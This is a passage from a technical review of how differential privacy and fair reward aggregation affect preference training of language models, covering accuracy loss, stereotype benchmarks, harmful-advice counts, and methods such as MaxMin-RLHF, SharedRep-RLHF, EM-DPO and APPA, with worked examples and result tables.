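Private fine-tuning lost most of the benefit of the new articles. On AI, the model at ε = 8 was slightly less accurate than the original, though the difference could be chance. Five graduate students rated claims from a sample of the AI articles. Among articles that the automatic system had scored at 50% or more, the average rating for correctness was 0.51 without privacy and 0.43 at ε = 16. The average rating for support from the source text fell further, from 0.54 to 0.32.

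The loss was larger when training was private from the start. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, entirely under DP-SGD with ε = 2. Its claims about science were correct 39.5% of the time, compared with 50.4% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size. GPT-2 XL scored about the same as VaultGemma, although GPT-2 XL's training data predates the articles.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Their privately fine-tuned models spread probability over more possible next words, much as a higher sampling temperature would. Unlike a higher temperature, the privacy noise also changed which words ranked highest on the new subjects. A model that has learned a fact poorly still generates text, so it is likely to write something false.

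Repeating a fact is not always enough for a privately trained model to learn it. In a separate test, GPT-2 trained on a set of invented facts for 15 passes. Without privacy protection, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even at that frequency.

Preference training may be less vulnerable, because it is meant mainly to change which answers a model tends to give rather than to teach it new facts. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning did not significantly harm GPT-J's existing knowledge. The danger would be greater if the preference records were the model's only source for a piece of information, such as a hospital's rule on when to send a patient to a specialist.

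### Stereotypes

Weaker learning seems more desirable when a model is learning a prejudice. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared VaultGemma with two non-private Gemma models. All three had been trained only to predict text, so this study doesn't cover preference training either.

The first group of tests measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a comparable one without the stereotype. A score of 50% is neutral.

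| Test | VaultGemma (1B, ε = 2) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 62.6% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 52.0% | 54.1% | 57.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| WinoBias, where occupation matters | 50.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| WinoBias, where grammar is enough | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

VaultGemma had the lowest score in the first four tests. On the first StereoSet test, it still chose a meaningful sentence over an unrelated one 97% of the time, about as often as the other models. This suggests that its low scores were not simply the result of noise making its choices more random, which would push scores towards 50%. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that private training weakened learned associations between groups and stereotypes. The WinoBias results fit this explanation, because the difference appears only where the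 model has to rely on learned information about men, women and occupations.

The advantage was less consistent when the models wrote text. On prompts from the BOLD dataset, the average gap in how favourably VaultGemma portrayed men and women was 0.75 percentage points, compared with 5.4 and 4.0 for the other models. On the HolisticBias dataset, the gap between men and women in the sentiment of the text was 2.2 points for VaultGemma and 0.4 for each of the others. Tests with multiple-choice questions and tables of personal data were uninformative because the models mostly performed near chance.

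Tenorio and colleagues found only one publicly available language model pretrained with DP-SGD, VaultGemma. As a result, neither their study nor the comparison by Ramesh and colleagues can separate the effect of privacy from the effects of VaultGemma's other features.

### Harmful answers and refusals

Developers often use preference training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so it matters whether noise weakens this behaviour. Most private-alignment experiments can't show this, because they score safety and general quality together. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* asks its judge which answer is "more helpful and harmless", so a gain in helpfulness could hide a loss in harmlessness. Weng and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset designed for safety, but they reported an overall win rate, not the rate of harmful answers.

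Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, provides the most direct measurement. He trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations between doctors and patients, using DP-SGD for fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO. No person compared the answers. Bhujel treated the doctor's reply as preferred and had another model write a less expert reply to serve as the rejected one. Automatic checks then looked for harmful advice and invented information in 500 answers from each model:

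| Model | Answers with harmful advice | Answers with invented information |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 5 |
| PPO, no privacy | 6 | 4 |
| Private PPO, ε = 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Private PPO, ε = 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Private PPO, ε = 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Private PPO, ε = 7 | 2 | 7 |

Private preference training did not increase harmful advice compared with non-private PPO, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain the differences. Bhujel concludes that private training improved safety and gave the lowest rates of invented information, but in the full comparison, non-private PPO gave fewer answers with invented information than any private version. Neither harmful advice nor invented information rose or fell steadily with ε, and automatic checks are a poor substitute for a doctor's judgement.

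Bhujel also found that the private models were biased towards answering "yes" to questions about biomedical research. At ε = 1, the model was right on 97% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 5% of those whose answer was "no". Non-private PPO scored 83% and 52%. The original model already had this bias, scoring 100% and under 1%, so the noise seems to have prevented training from correcting it. Bhujel instead says that the noise created the bias.

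The same explanation may apply to safety. If the original model already refuses dangerous requests, weak private training may leave that behaviour largely intact, but the noise could stop a model from learning to refuse if it has to learn this from the private records. Bhujel's experiment can't test this because he removed rejected answers that contained obvious refusals and didn't measure how often the final models refused.

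In an example from Cho and Sun, a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive, and the preferred answer in the dataset is that the number is not available. The system gave a made-up number when a private reward model at ε = 1 chose from two or four sampled answers, but declined when it chose from eight or more. The reward model could select a good refusal only if the reference model had generated one.

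A developer can also try to train a model directly to withhold private information, without differential privacy. Yang and colleagues added training records in which the preferred answer withholds an invented identifier and the rejected one reveals it. As they added more of these records, a model with 270 million parameters favoured the more harmless answer less often, on 42.7% of test records, down from 46.1%, while its accuracy on helpfulness held steady. A 2-billion-parameter model showed no consistent decline. Both models scored below 50% on harmlessness throughout, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that have already learned to be harmless.

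## What fairness across users requires

Preference training can fail a minority even without privacy noise. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed this in *No Preference Left Behind*, where they used DPO to train GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on simulated dialogues about global issues. Each opinion was as common in the data as in a survey of the country concerned. When the preferred answer in a test record expressed the most common opinion, the reward margin in favour of that answer grew during training. The margin was negative and kept falling when the preferred answer expressed the least common opinion, so further training served people with that opinion worse.

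Of the 100 users who compare answers A and B, 10 want B. As the margin in favour of A rises from 0 to 2.2, the margin in favour of B falls from 0 to −2.2. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is absent from the record, such as the user's income. A single reward model has to merge the choices of richer and poorer users into one ranking, with no data to distinguish the two groups.

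With three or more answers, the ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer happened to collect. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that with unlimited data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often an answer would win against an alternative drawn from the dataset. In their example, the population consists of two equally large types of user with these rewards:

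| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Y has the highest average reward and narrowly beats X in direct comparisons, winning 50.2% of the time. But X beats Z 57% of the time and Y beats Z only 52% of the time, so comparisons with Z favor X. If X and Y are equally common in the dataset, DPO ranks Y first when Z makes up 2% of the answers but X first when Z makes up 4%, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases.

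The problem is fairly common in real opinion data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top-ranked option for 136.

### Four ways to combine rewards

Suppose a majority of 90 people and a minority of 10 score three answers. One is the majority's favourite, one is a compromise, and one pleases both groups equally. A group's regret is the score it gives its favourite answer minus the score it gives the answer it receives.

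| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average over people | Average over groups | Lower of the two scores | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Compromise | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.825 | 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Equal | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Answer chosen | | | Favourite | Compromise | Equal | Compromise |

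Averaging over people is the utilitarian rule, under which everyone counts the same. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it in 1955. He proved that if each person and society as a whole choose consistently between gambles, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the axioms behind this kind of sum as widely accepted and takes the summed reward as the natural target for RLHF. The obvious objection is that the 10 get nothing here, and would get nothing on any question if they were always in the minority.

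Averaging over groups gives each group equal weight whatever its size, much as the US Senate does with states. Each member of the minority then counts nine times as much as a member of the majority. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer split the majority into five groups of 18, the favourite would win with an average of 0.833, against 0.808 for the compromise.

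Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score follows the egalitarian rule, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off people fare. This choice can greatly reduce the total score. Moving from the compromise to the equal answer raises the scores of 10 people by 0.10 each and lowers those of 90 people by 0.15 each, a total gain of 1 and a total loss of 13.5.

Shirali and colleagues have a more technical objection to the egalitarian rule. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 1 to all the minority's scores leaves every choice probability unchanged. But the minority's scores become 1.00, 1.60 and 1.70, and the majority now has the lower score for each answer. The rule then picks the majority's favourite, which is the worst answer for the minority it was meant to protect. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards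 avoid this problem. A developer who wants to use the minimum therefore has to set each group's zero point some other way, for instance by measuring how much each group gains over the reference model.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes minimising the largest regret. This rule avoids the problem because regret is a difference. (The proof covers only rules that score each answer independently of the others.) But under this rule, adding an irrelevant option can change which answer wins. Suppose a fourth answer scores 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. Its largest regret is 1, which is too high for it to win. But it raises the minority's regret for the compromise to 0.40, so the equal answer, whose largest regret is 0.30, now wins.

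### A dial between the average and the minimum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, connect the average and the minimum with a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory. For N people with rewards rᵢ(y), the combined reward is

R(y) = (1/α) · log [ (1/N) Σ e^(α·rᵢ(y)) ]

At α = 0, the formula becomes the plain average. As α falls towards −∞, low rewards dominate the sum and R approaches the minimum. Positive values of α instead favour the most enthusiastic people.

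In the example with 90 and 10 people, the majority's favourite wins when α is above about −1.3, the compromise wins between about −1.3 and −23, and the equal answer wins below that. So a developer can stop ignoring the minority without accepting the full sacrifice that the egalitarian rule requires. These thresholds depend on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times as large, they would be about −0.13 and −2.3, so a developer can't choose α sensibly without knowing the scale of the rewards.

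Any rule that responds to how strongly people feel also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues point to online ratings, where users give extreme scores to pull the overall score towards their own view. Their remedy, borrowed from auction theory, has each person report a probability for every answer instead of choosing one, and sets a charge that depends on the report so that honesty is the best strategy. It is hard to see how a chatbot's operator could charge people who rate its answers for free.

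### When the worst-off group is small

*MaxMin-RLHF* turns the egalitarian rule into a training method with two stages:

1. Start with one reward model for each expected group. Assign every person to the model that best explains their choices, retrain each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments settle.
2. Train a single policy. At each step, find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, and update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward.

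The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. A single reward model trained on two groups of equal size correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The accompanying theorem gives a lower bound on how far a single-reward policy falls short for a group. This bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

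The paper then compared policies by how often their answers beat those of the original 7-billion-parameter model. On one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other, while a policy trained with a single reward from a ten-to-one mixture won 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward also trained on equal groups. Compared with that baseline, MaxMin-RLHF improved the worse-served group's win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points on the three pairs of groups. With 50 test prompts, these differences amount to at most three prompts.

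A minority's reward model is the hardest to learn because the minority supplies the fewest records. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the smaller experiments from the original MaxMin-RLHF paper with minorities of different sizes and found that the method needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the two groups near parity. The usual bound on the error of a separate reward model shrinks with the square root of the group's number of records, so a group with 1% of the data has a bound about ten times as large as one for the whole dataset. The egalitarian rule then directs training towards this group using the least accurate reward model.

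SharedRep-RLHF assumes that groups have some traits in common. It writes the reward for group u as

r(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B · w_u

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features from a frozen language model, B is a d × K matrix learned from everyone's records, and w_u contains K weights for the group. Each column of B represents a trait such as brevity, and the weights express how much the group cares about each trait. With GPT-2, which has 768 features, and K = 2, the minority's own records have to determine only two weights instead of 768.

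Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences on two tasks. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted positive ones that were also fairly short. For school mathematics, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority detailed ones. The average minority scores were:

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
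|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. For reviews, sharing helped most where the minority was smallest. In mathematics, it helped most at a minority share of 5%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better once the share reached 15%, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own and no longer benefited from a model that forced it to share traits. The researchers built a common trait into both tasks, so the results provide little evidence about groups with nothing in common.

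The main theoretical bound in SharedRep-RLHF is too strong. It implies that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however few records that group supplied. This can't be true for a group with no records, because the data would contain no information about its weights.

### One fair policy or several models

All these rules select a single policy for everyone. If the developer instead trained one model per group, the majority could get its favourite answer, with a score of 1.00, and the minority could get the equal answer, with a score of 0.70. The average over people would be 0.97, higher than with any shared answer, and the minority would do as well as under the egalitarian rule.

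Chidambaram and colleagues train such models with a method called EM-DPO. It starts with several copies of the policy and uses how well each copy predicts a person's choices to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each type. It then retrains every copy with DPO on all the records, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats the process. A second method uses the estimates to train one shared policy, giving more weight to whichever type has the largest regret.

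They tested both on simulated users from four countries, whose choices followed national opinion surveys. The separate EM-DPO models brought modest and uneven gains over ordinary DPO. For British users, the smallest group with 15% of the data, the best-fitting model predicted choices with 71.0% accuracy, against 68.1% for ordinary DPO. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points for Pakistan but fell by 1.7 for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. The fair shared policy reduced the largest regret for any country from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73.

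Those accuracies assume that each user gets the right model, but in practice the system has to work out which group a user belongs to. If it mistakes a member of the minority for one of the majority with probability p, that person's expected score is 0.70 × (1 − p). Once p exceeds 1/7, or about 14%, the shared compromise policy would serve them better. To identify users well, the system has to keep a profile of each one. Park and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the data each profile needs. One learns a common representation of answers from everyone and only a short list of weights from each user. The other pools similar users into clusters.

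Another reason for a single policy, given by Shirali and colleagues, is that on questions of truth or safety a widely accepted answer may matter more than individual taste. A developer could also aim for a model whose answers vary as much as the population's opinions do. Yao and colleagues designed GDPO for this purpose. The model first picks an opinion with a probability that matches the share of the population that holds it, then writes an answer expressing that opinion. This represents the minority accurately across many answers but does little for its individual members. If the model gave the equal answer 10% of the time and the majority's favourite otherwise, a member of the minority could expect a score of only 0.07.

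### What the developer has to know

Even the average reward across people can't be determined from anonymous labels. Suppose 60% of labels favour A over B. Everyone might prefer A by a reward margin of 0.4, or 70% of people might prefer A by 1.8 while the other 30% prefer B by 10. Both populations produce the same 60% split, but the average reward favours A in the first and B in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that no training method can resolve such cases, however much anonymous data it uses.

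Linking two labels to the same person makes it much easier to tell whether people waver or hold fixed but opposing views. Either could produce a 90–10 split between A and B, and in both cases labels from two different people disagree 18% of the time. If we ask one person twice, the two labels still disagree 18% of the time when everyone wavers, but never when views are fixed. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that subtracting the same-person disagreement rate from the rate between different people exactly measures the lasting disagreement between people, provided that a person's repeated answers vary independently. This assumption fails if people remember what they said. Some disagreement may also come from people who have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. To detect that, the developer has to let them abstain.

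Few datasets contain such repeats. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of labels to estimate how much reward margins vary between people, and add an approximate correction for this variation to DPO. An exact method exists when every type of user labels every pair of answers. If each type follows the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of their individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of their margins. Training only on the pairs on which all types agree therefore recovers the average margin.

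This raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% in a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three simulated user types. But it discards every record on which the types disagree, and two types with margins of 3 in opposite directions would agree on only 9% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss of this direct kind can use the discarded records and still find the right policy. They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data before running DPO.

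Asking people a different question can make up for the lack of linked labels. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which each person gives one label and half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every two-way comparison then splits 50–50, since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. The data look the same as if nobody had a preference, and adding users would not distinguish the two cases.

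Choices among three answers reveal the division. Suppose half the people give three answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. When everyone picks their favourite, the first and third answers each get 44% of the choices and the second gets 12%. If nobody had a preference, each would get 33%. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem to show that choices among at least three answers are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires that rewards be weighted sums of known features, that the answers vary enough in those features, that what people see not depend on their tastes, and that very extreme tastes be rare.

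The practical benefit was much smaller than the theorem might suggest. In a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, EM-DPO predicted the choices of the two opposed types with 58% accuracy when users chose among three phrases, and with 52% and 55% accuracy when they chose between two. Models trained with users' types known reached 76% and 77%.

For privacy, three-way choices have the advantage that the developer can learn how tastes are distributed without keeping any link between a person's records. They don't reveal which type a particular person belongs to, so the developer still can't give each user the right model without learning more about them. The rules differ in what they require:

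| Aim | What the developer must know | Protection that gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average over people | How strongly people prefer each answer, from linked labels, three-way choices or labels from every type | Anonymous two-way labels |
| Highest average over groups | The same, and the group each person belongs to | Removing demographic data |
| Highest minimum | Each group's reward, with a common zero point | Secure aggregation across groups |
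| Smallest regret | Each group's reward and the best it could get | Secure aggregation across groups |
| A model for each type | Each type's reward, and the type of whoever is asking | Not keeping profiles of users |

Some of these conflicts are avoidable. MaxMin-RLHF needs no demographic data because it finds groups from people's choices, although it needs each person's labels linked together. Other methods cluster users privately. Secure aggregation rules out computing an exact minimum because the server receives only a sum. But Park and colleagues' formula needs only the sum of e^(α·rᵢ), so clients that can estimate their own rewards could use it with a strongly negative α to approximate the egalitarian rule. A server can also adjust each group's weight based on the scores the group reports.

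Randomly flipping labels is harder to work around because it obscures the patterns that distinguish disagreement from chance. Suppose each person labels the same pair twice and a privacy budget of 1 covers both labels, so each gets 0.5. In the divided population of 90 and 10, the difference between how often two people's labels disagree and how often one person's two labels disagree shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 1.

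## Fair aggregation when the server cannot see the data

A server that receives only averaged model updates can't tell which group the policy serves worst. It can find out by sampling answers from the policy and sending them to every group to score. Each group scores the answers with a preference model that reflects its own data and returns only the scores. The server combines these scores into a reward and updates the policy with PPO. The policy stays on the server, so the groups never have to train or run it. They also keep their preference records, but the server sees how much each group likes each answer.

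### Predicting what a group prefers

Each group needs a model that can score answers on its behalf. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses federated averaging to train one small transformer that can serve every group. The transformer takes a few survey questions, with the share of a group that chose each answer, and predicts that group's shares for a new question. Because these examples determine whose opinions it predicts, even a group that took no part in training can use it by supplying its own examples.

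Srewa and colleagues tested the predictor on the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, training on 60% of the groups and evaluating on the rest. Its alignment score was about 4% higher than that of a centrally trained version, and it was about as fair across groups. It converged after 634 rounds, compared with 1,180 passes through the data for the central version, which they describe as 46% faster. But each round included six local passes, or about 3,800 passes in total, so the method reduces rounds of communication but not computation.

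The server weights each group's updates by the size of its dataset, so the predictions are probably best for the groups with the most survey data. Any errors in the predictions for groups with less data carry over into the rewards.

### How APPA weights the groups

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses these predictions to train a policy. For each survey question, the policy estimates the share of people who would choose each answer. A group's reward is 1 minus the distance between this estimate and the predictor's estimate for the group. In a second task, the policy ranks the answers and is rewarded for matching the group's ranking. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

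APPA is a compromise between averaging the groups' rewards and using only the lowest one. It gives every group some weight, but more to groups that have done badly so far. After each training step, the server updates a running average for each group g:

h_g ← 0.8 · h_g + 0.2 · (the group's average reward in this step)

It then computes the group's weight for the next step:

α_g = e^((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ e^((1 − h_k)/0.1)

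where the sum runs over all groups k. This is a reversed softmax. An ordinary softmax gives the most weight to the largest number, but here the group with the lowest average gets the most. With N groups, the combined reward for an answer is

R = log [ (1/N) Σ e^(α_g · r_g) ]

This resembles Park and colleagues' formula, except that each group has its own α and the factor 1/α is missing. Because the exponents are small, R behaves much like a weighted average.

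APPA uses the weights only while the groups' rewards differ noticeably. For each question, the server divides the standard deviation of the groups' rewards by their mean and calls the result the coefficient of variation, or CoV. The fairness index is the average over questions of

1 / (1 + CoV²)

It equals 1 when all groups have the same reward. Once it reaches 0.99, the server switches to a plain average.

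Suppose two groups have rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 on the only question, and running averages equal to those rewards. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so CoV² is about 0.0204 and the index is 0.98. That is below the threshold, so the server uses the weights. They are proportional to e² and e⁴, or about 7.4 and 54.6, which gives 0.12 for the first group and 0.88 for the second. Because α also appears in the exponent, the second group's influence is larger still, and a small rise in its reward increases R about 11 times as much as the same rise for the first group.

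The index depends on where the reward scale starts. Rewards of 0.2 and 0 have the same gap as rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 and would produce the same weights, but the first pair's index is only 0.5. Two groups that both receive 0.3 have a perfect index of 1, although the policy serves both badly.

### What the experiments found

APPA's forerunner used the same reversed softmax but switched to the plain average once the index reached 0.9. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested it on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the Pew surveys. On two of the main measures for predicting shares, the model's index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before reinforcement learning. The adaptive rule would therefore have been a plain average from the start, and with these two measures as rewards, the two methods gave nearly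 the same results.

The earlier paper's adaptive rule did make a difference when the model ranked answers. On the Borda score, which gives more credit for placing the top answers correctly, it had the highest fairness index (0.95) and the highest average score (0.61). But the worst-served country scored 0.45, slightly below the 0.47 it scored with plain averaging.

APPA raised the threshold to 0.99, and Srewa and colleagues tested it on three models with two sets of survey data, GlobalOpinionQA for countries and OpinionQA for American demographic groups. These are the worst-served group's Borda scores for ranking:

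| Dataset | Model | Original model | Fine-tuned on majority answers | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| OpinionQA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
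| OpinionQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| OpinionQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The gain of up to 28% for the worst-served group comes from the first row, where APPA scored 0.461 and the average rule scored 0.359. Much of that difference arises because the average rule lowered the group's score from the original model's 0.434. APPA improved on the original model by only 6%.

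Results for American demographic groups were much weaker. The minimum rule served the worst-off group better than APPA for two of the three models. For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning on the majority's answers did better than any of the three rules. The scores were also low. A random ranking of four answers would score 0.25 on average, so the worst-off group's score would be little better than chance on four-answer questions.

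APPA did better when the models predicted shares instead. On GlobalOpinionQA, the worst-served country scored 0.843 with Gemma, 0.834 with Llama and 0.809 with Qwen under APPA, compared with 0.812, 0.802 and 0.706 under the average rule. On OpinionQA, APPA raised the worst-served group's score by about 0.02 for both Gemma and Llama. The exception was Qwen on OpinionQA, where APPA's average score was 0.780, compared with 0.823 for the minimum rule. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's small size.

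Fairer weights probably don't explain all of APPA's gains. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma's worst-served country on GlobalOpinionQA was only 0.007 below the average country, and after APPA it was 0.018 below. Gaps of this size give the worst-served country only about 7% to 20% more weight than an average one. Yet APPA had a higher average score than the average rule, 0.861 against 0.839. The average rule is designed to maximise the average score, so it should have scored higher if both runs had trained equally well. With Qwen, the average rule left the model slightly worse than the original, which suggests that training had failed.

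The fairness index can rise even as this gap widens. Gemma's index rose from 0.94 to 0.999 while its worst-served country fell further behind the average. The index compares groups on each question separately, so it improves when different countries are no longer badly served on different questions, even if one country is now slightly worse off on most of them.

### Whose opinions the rewards represent

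In these experiments, every country or demographic group is a single client, so its members have no protection from whoever runs that client. A minority within the group can also go unnoticed. If a country's northern and southern regions disagree, the policy can earn a high reward by matching the national shares without suiting either region.

The demographic groups in OpinionQA also overlap. A white Protestant Republican man from the South belongs to at least five of them, so his answers could influence five clients' rewards. A privacy guarantee for such a person would have to cover all five.

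The predictor's estimates replace real opinions in both training and testing. If the predictor wrongly gives a country with little data opinions like its neighbours', APPA could train the policy to match the neighbours' views, and the country could still get a high score. Srewa and colleagues use predictions because many countries answered only some of the questions, but testing on questions with real answers would show how much these errors matter.

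### What the rewards reveal

APPA's server needs each group's reward to update that group's running average and weight. Secure aggregation would hide these rewards, since the server would receive only their sum.

The rewards themselves can reveal a group's preferences. In the religious community of 40, for example, 38 members prefer answers that advise against a certain treatment. A server could submit the estimate that everyone prefers such answers. APPA's main reward for GlobalOpinionQA uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of shares. If the community's predictor is accurate, the reward would be about 0.97, compared with 0.69 for an evenly divided community. The server can calculate the share from the reward, so a single query reveals that about 95% of the community prefers such answers. An honest server wouldn't submit such queries, but it could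 still learn a great deal from thousands of ordinary ones.

The conflict is not as absolute as it looks, because every quantity that APPA needs can be written as a sum:

1. Each group keeps its own running average h_g and sends e^((1 − h_g)/0.1) through secure aggregation. The server returns the total, from which each group computes its own weight.
2. For each answer, the groups send e^(α_g · r_g), r_g and r_g², again through secure aggregation.
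3. The server computes the combined reward from the first total and the fairness index from the other two.

The server would then never see any individual group's reward. The published algorithm doesn't work this way, and the change would require an extra exchange of messages at every step. It would also protect groups less well when there are only a few of them than when there are hundreds. With only two groups, each could subtract its own contribution from the total in step 1 and learn the other's running average.

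Hiding the rewards would also make cheating harder to notice. A group can gain influence by understating how satisfied it is. In the example with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the first group could subtract 0.3 from all its scores. Its ranking of the answers would stay the same, but once its running average reached 0.5, its weight would rise from 12% to 73%. A server that sees individual rewards might notice the sudden drop, but it couldn't prove the scores were false without the group's data.

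### Tests for leakage

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores that clients return to the server expose individual training records. Its system, Mixture-of-Rewards, trains models that answer questions about images. Each client trains its own reward model and keeps it local. The clients jointly train a small router that predicts which client's reward model is most relevant to a given image and answer. During reinforcement learning, the server sends each answer only to the client the router selects, which returns a single score.

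A membership inference attack on these scores did no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51. The attacker compared the scores for preferred and rejected answers, expecting a larger difference for records in the training data. Lu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct images from the router updates that clients send, but the results looked almost nothing like the originals.

These results are encouraging for individual records, but they come from one simple attack of each kind. One of the published detection rates must also be wrong, because it falls when the attacker is allowed more false alarms. More importantly, neither test measures what the server learns about a client's preferences, which the scores are meant to convey. The router reveals more about clients, because it is trained to recognise which client a record came from and so contains a rough description of every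 client's data.

Mixture-of-Rewards also raises doubts about comparing groups' rewards directly. Each client rescales its scores by its own mean and standard deviation. Without this step, accuracy on the clients' own types of question fell from 80% to 62%. APPA's clients all use the same predictor and formula, but groups with separately trained reward models might appear badly served only because their models give low scores.

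In the same test, APPA's forerunner scored 53%, below the 76% of the model before reinforcement learning. But the test questions had correct answers, and the clients differed mainly in their subjects. Choosing the most relevant client makes sense when one client has data about diagrams and another has data about maps, but it does not protect a minority that disagrees with the majority about the same question.

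### Noise or encryption

Developers who want to hide group-level information can encrypt it or add noise to it. In *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Wasif, Chen and colleagues compared differential privacy, which adds noise, with two forms of cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up numbers without decrypting each one, and secure multi-party computation splits each number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. They trained classifiers rather than language models, using images of digits and clothing, brain scans, and card payment records. They split each dataset among 50 simulated clients.

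They combined these protections with training methods meant to make accuracy more equal across clients. One, q-FedAvg, multiplies each client's update by the client's loss raised to the power q. At q = 1, a client with twice the loss has twice the weight, and at q = 0 the method becomes ordinary federated averaging.

Wasif and colleagues report that when clients had very different data, cryptography gave more equal results than differential privacy but required more computing. The more equal results are to be expected, because encryption leaves the updates essentially unchanged, while the noise added for differential privacy distorts them. They also report that differential privacy could make results less fair and that fairness methods could weaken privacy. Encryption can't replace noise, however, because the finished model can leak just as much whether or not the updates were encrypted.

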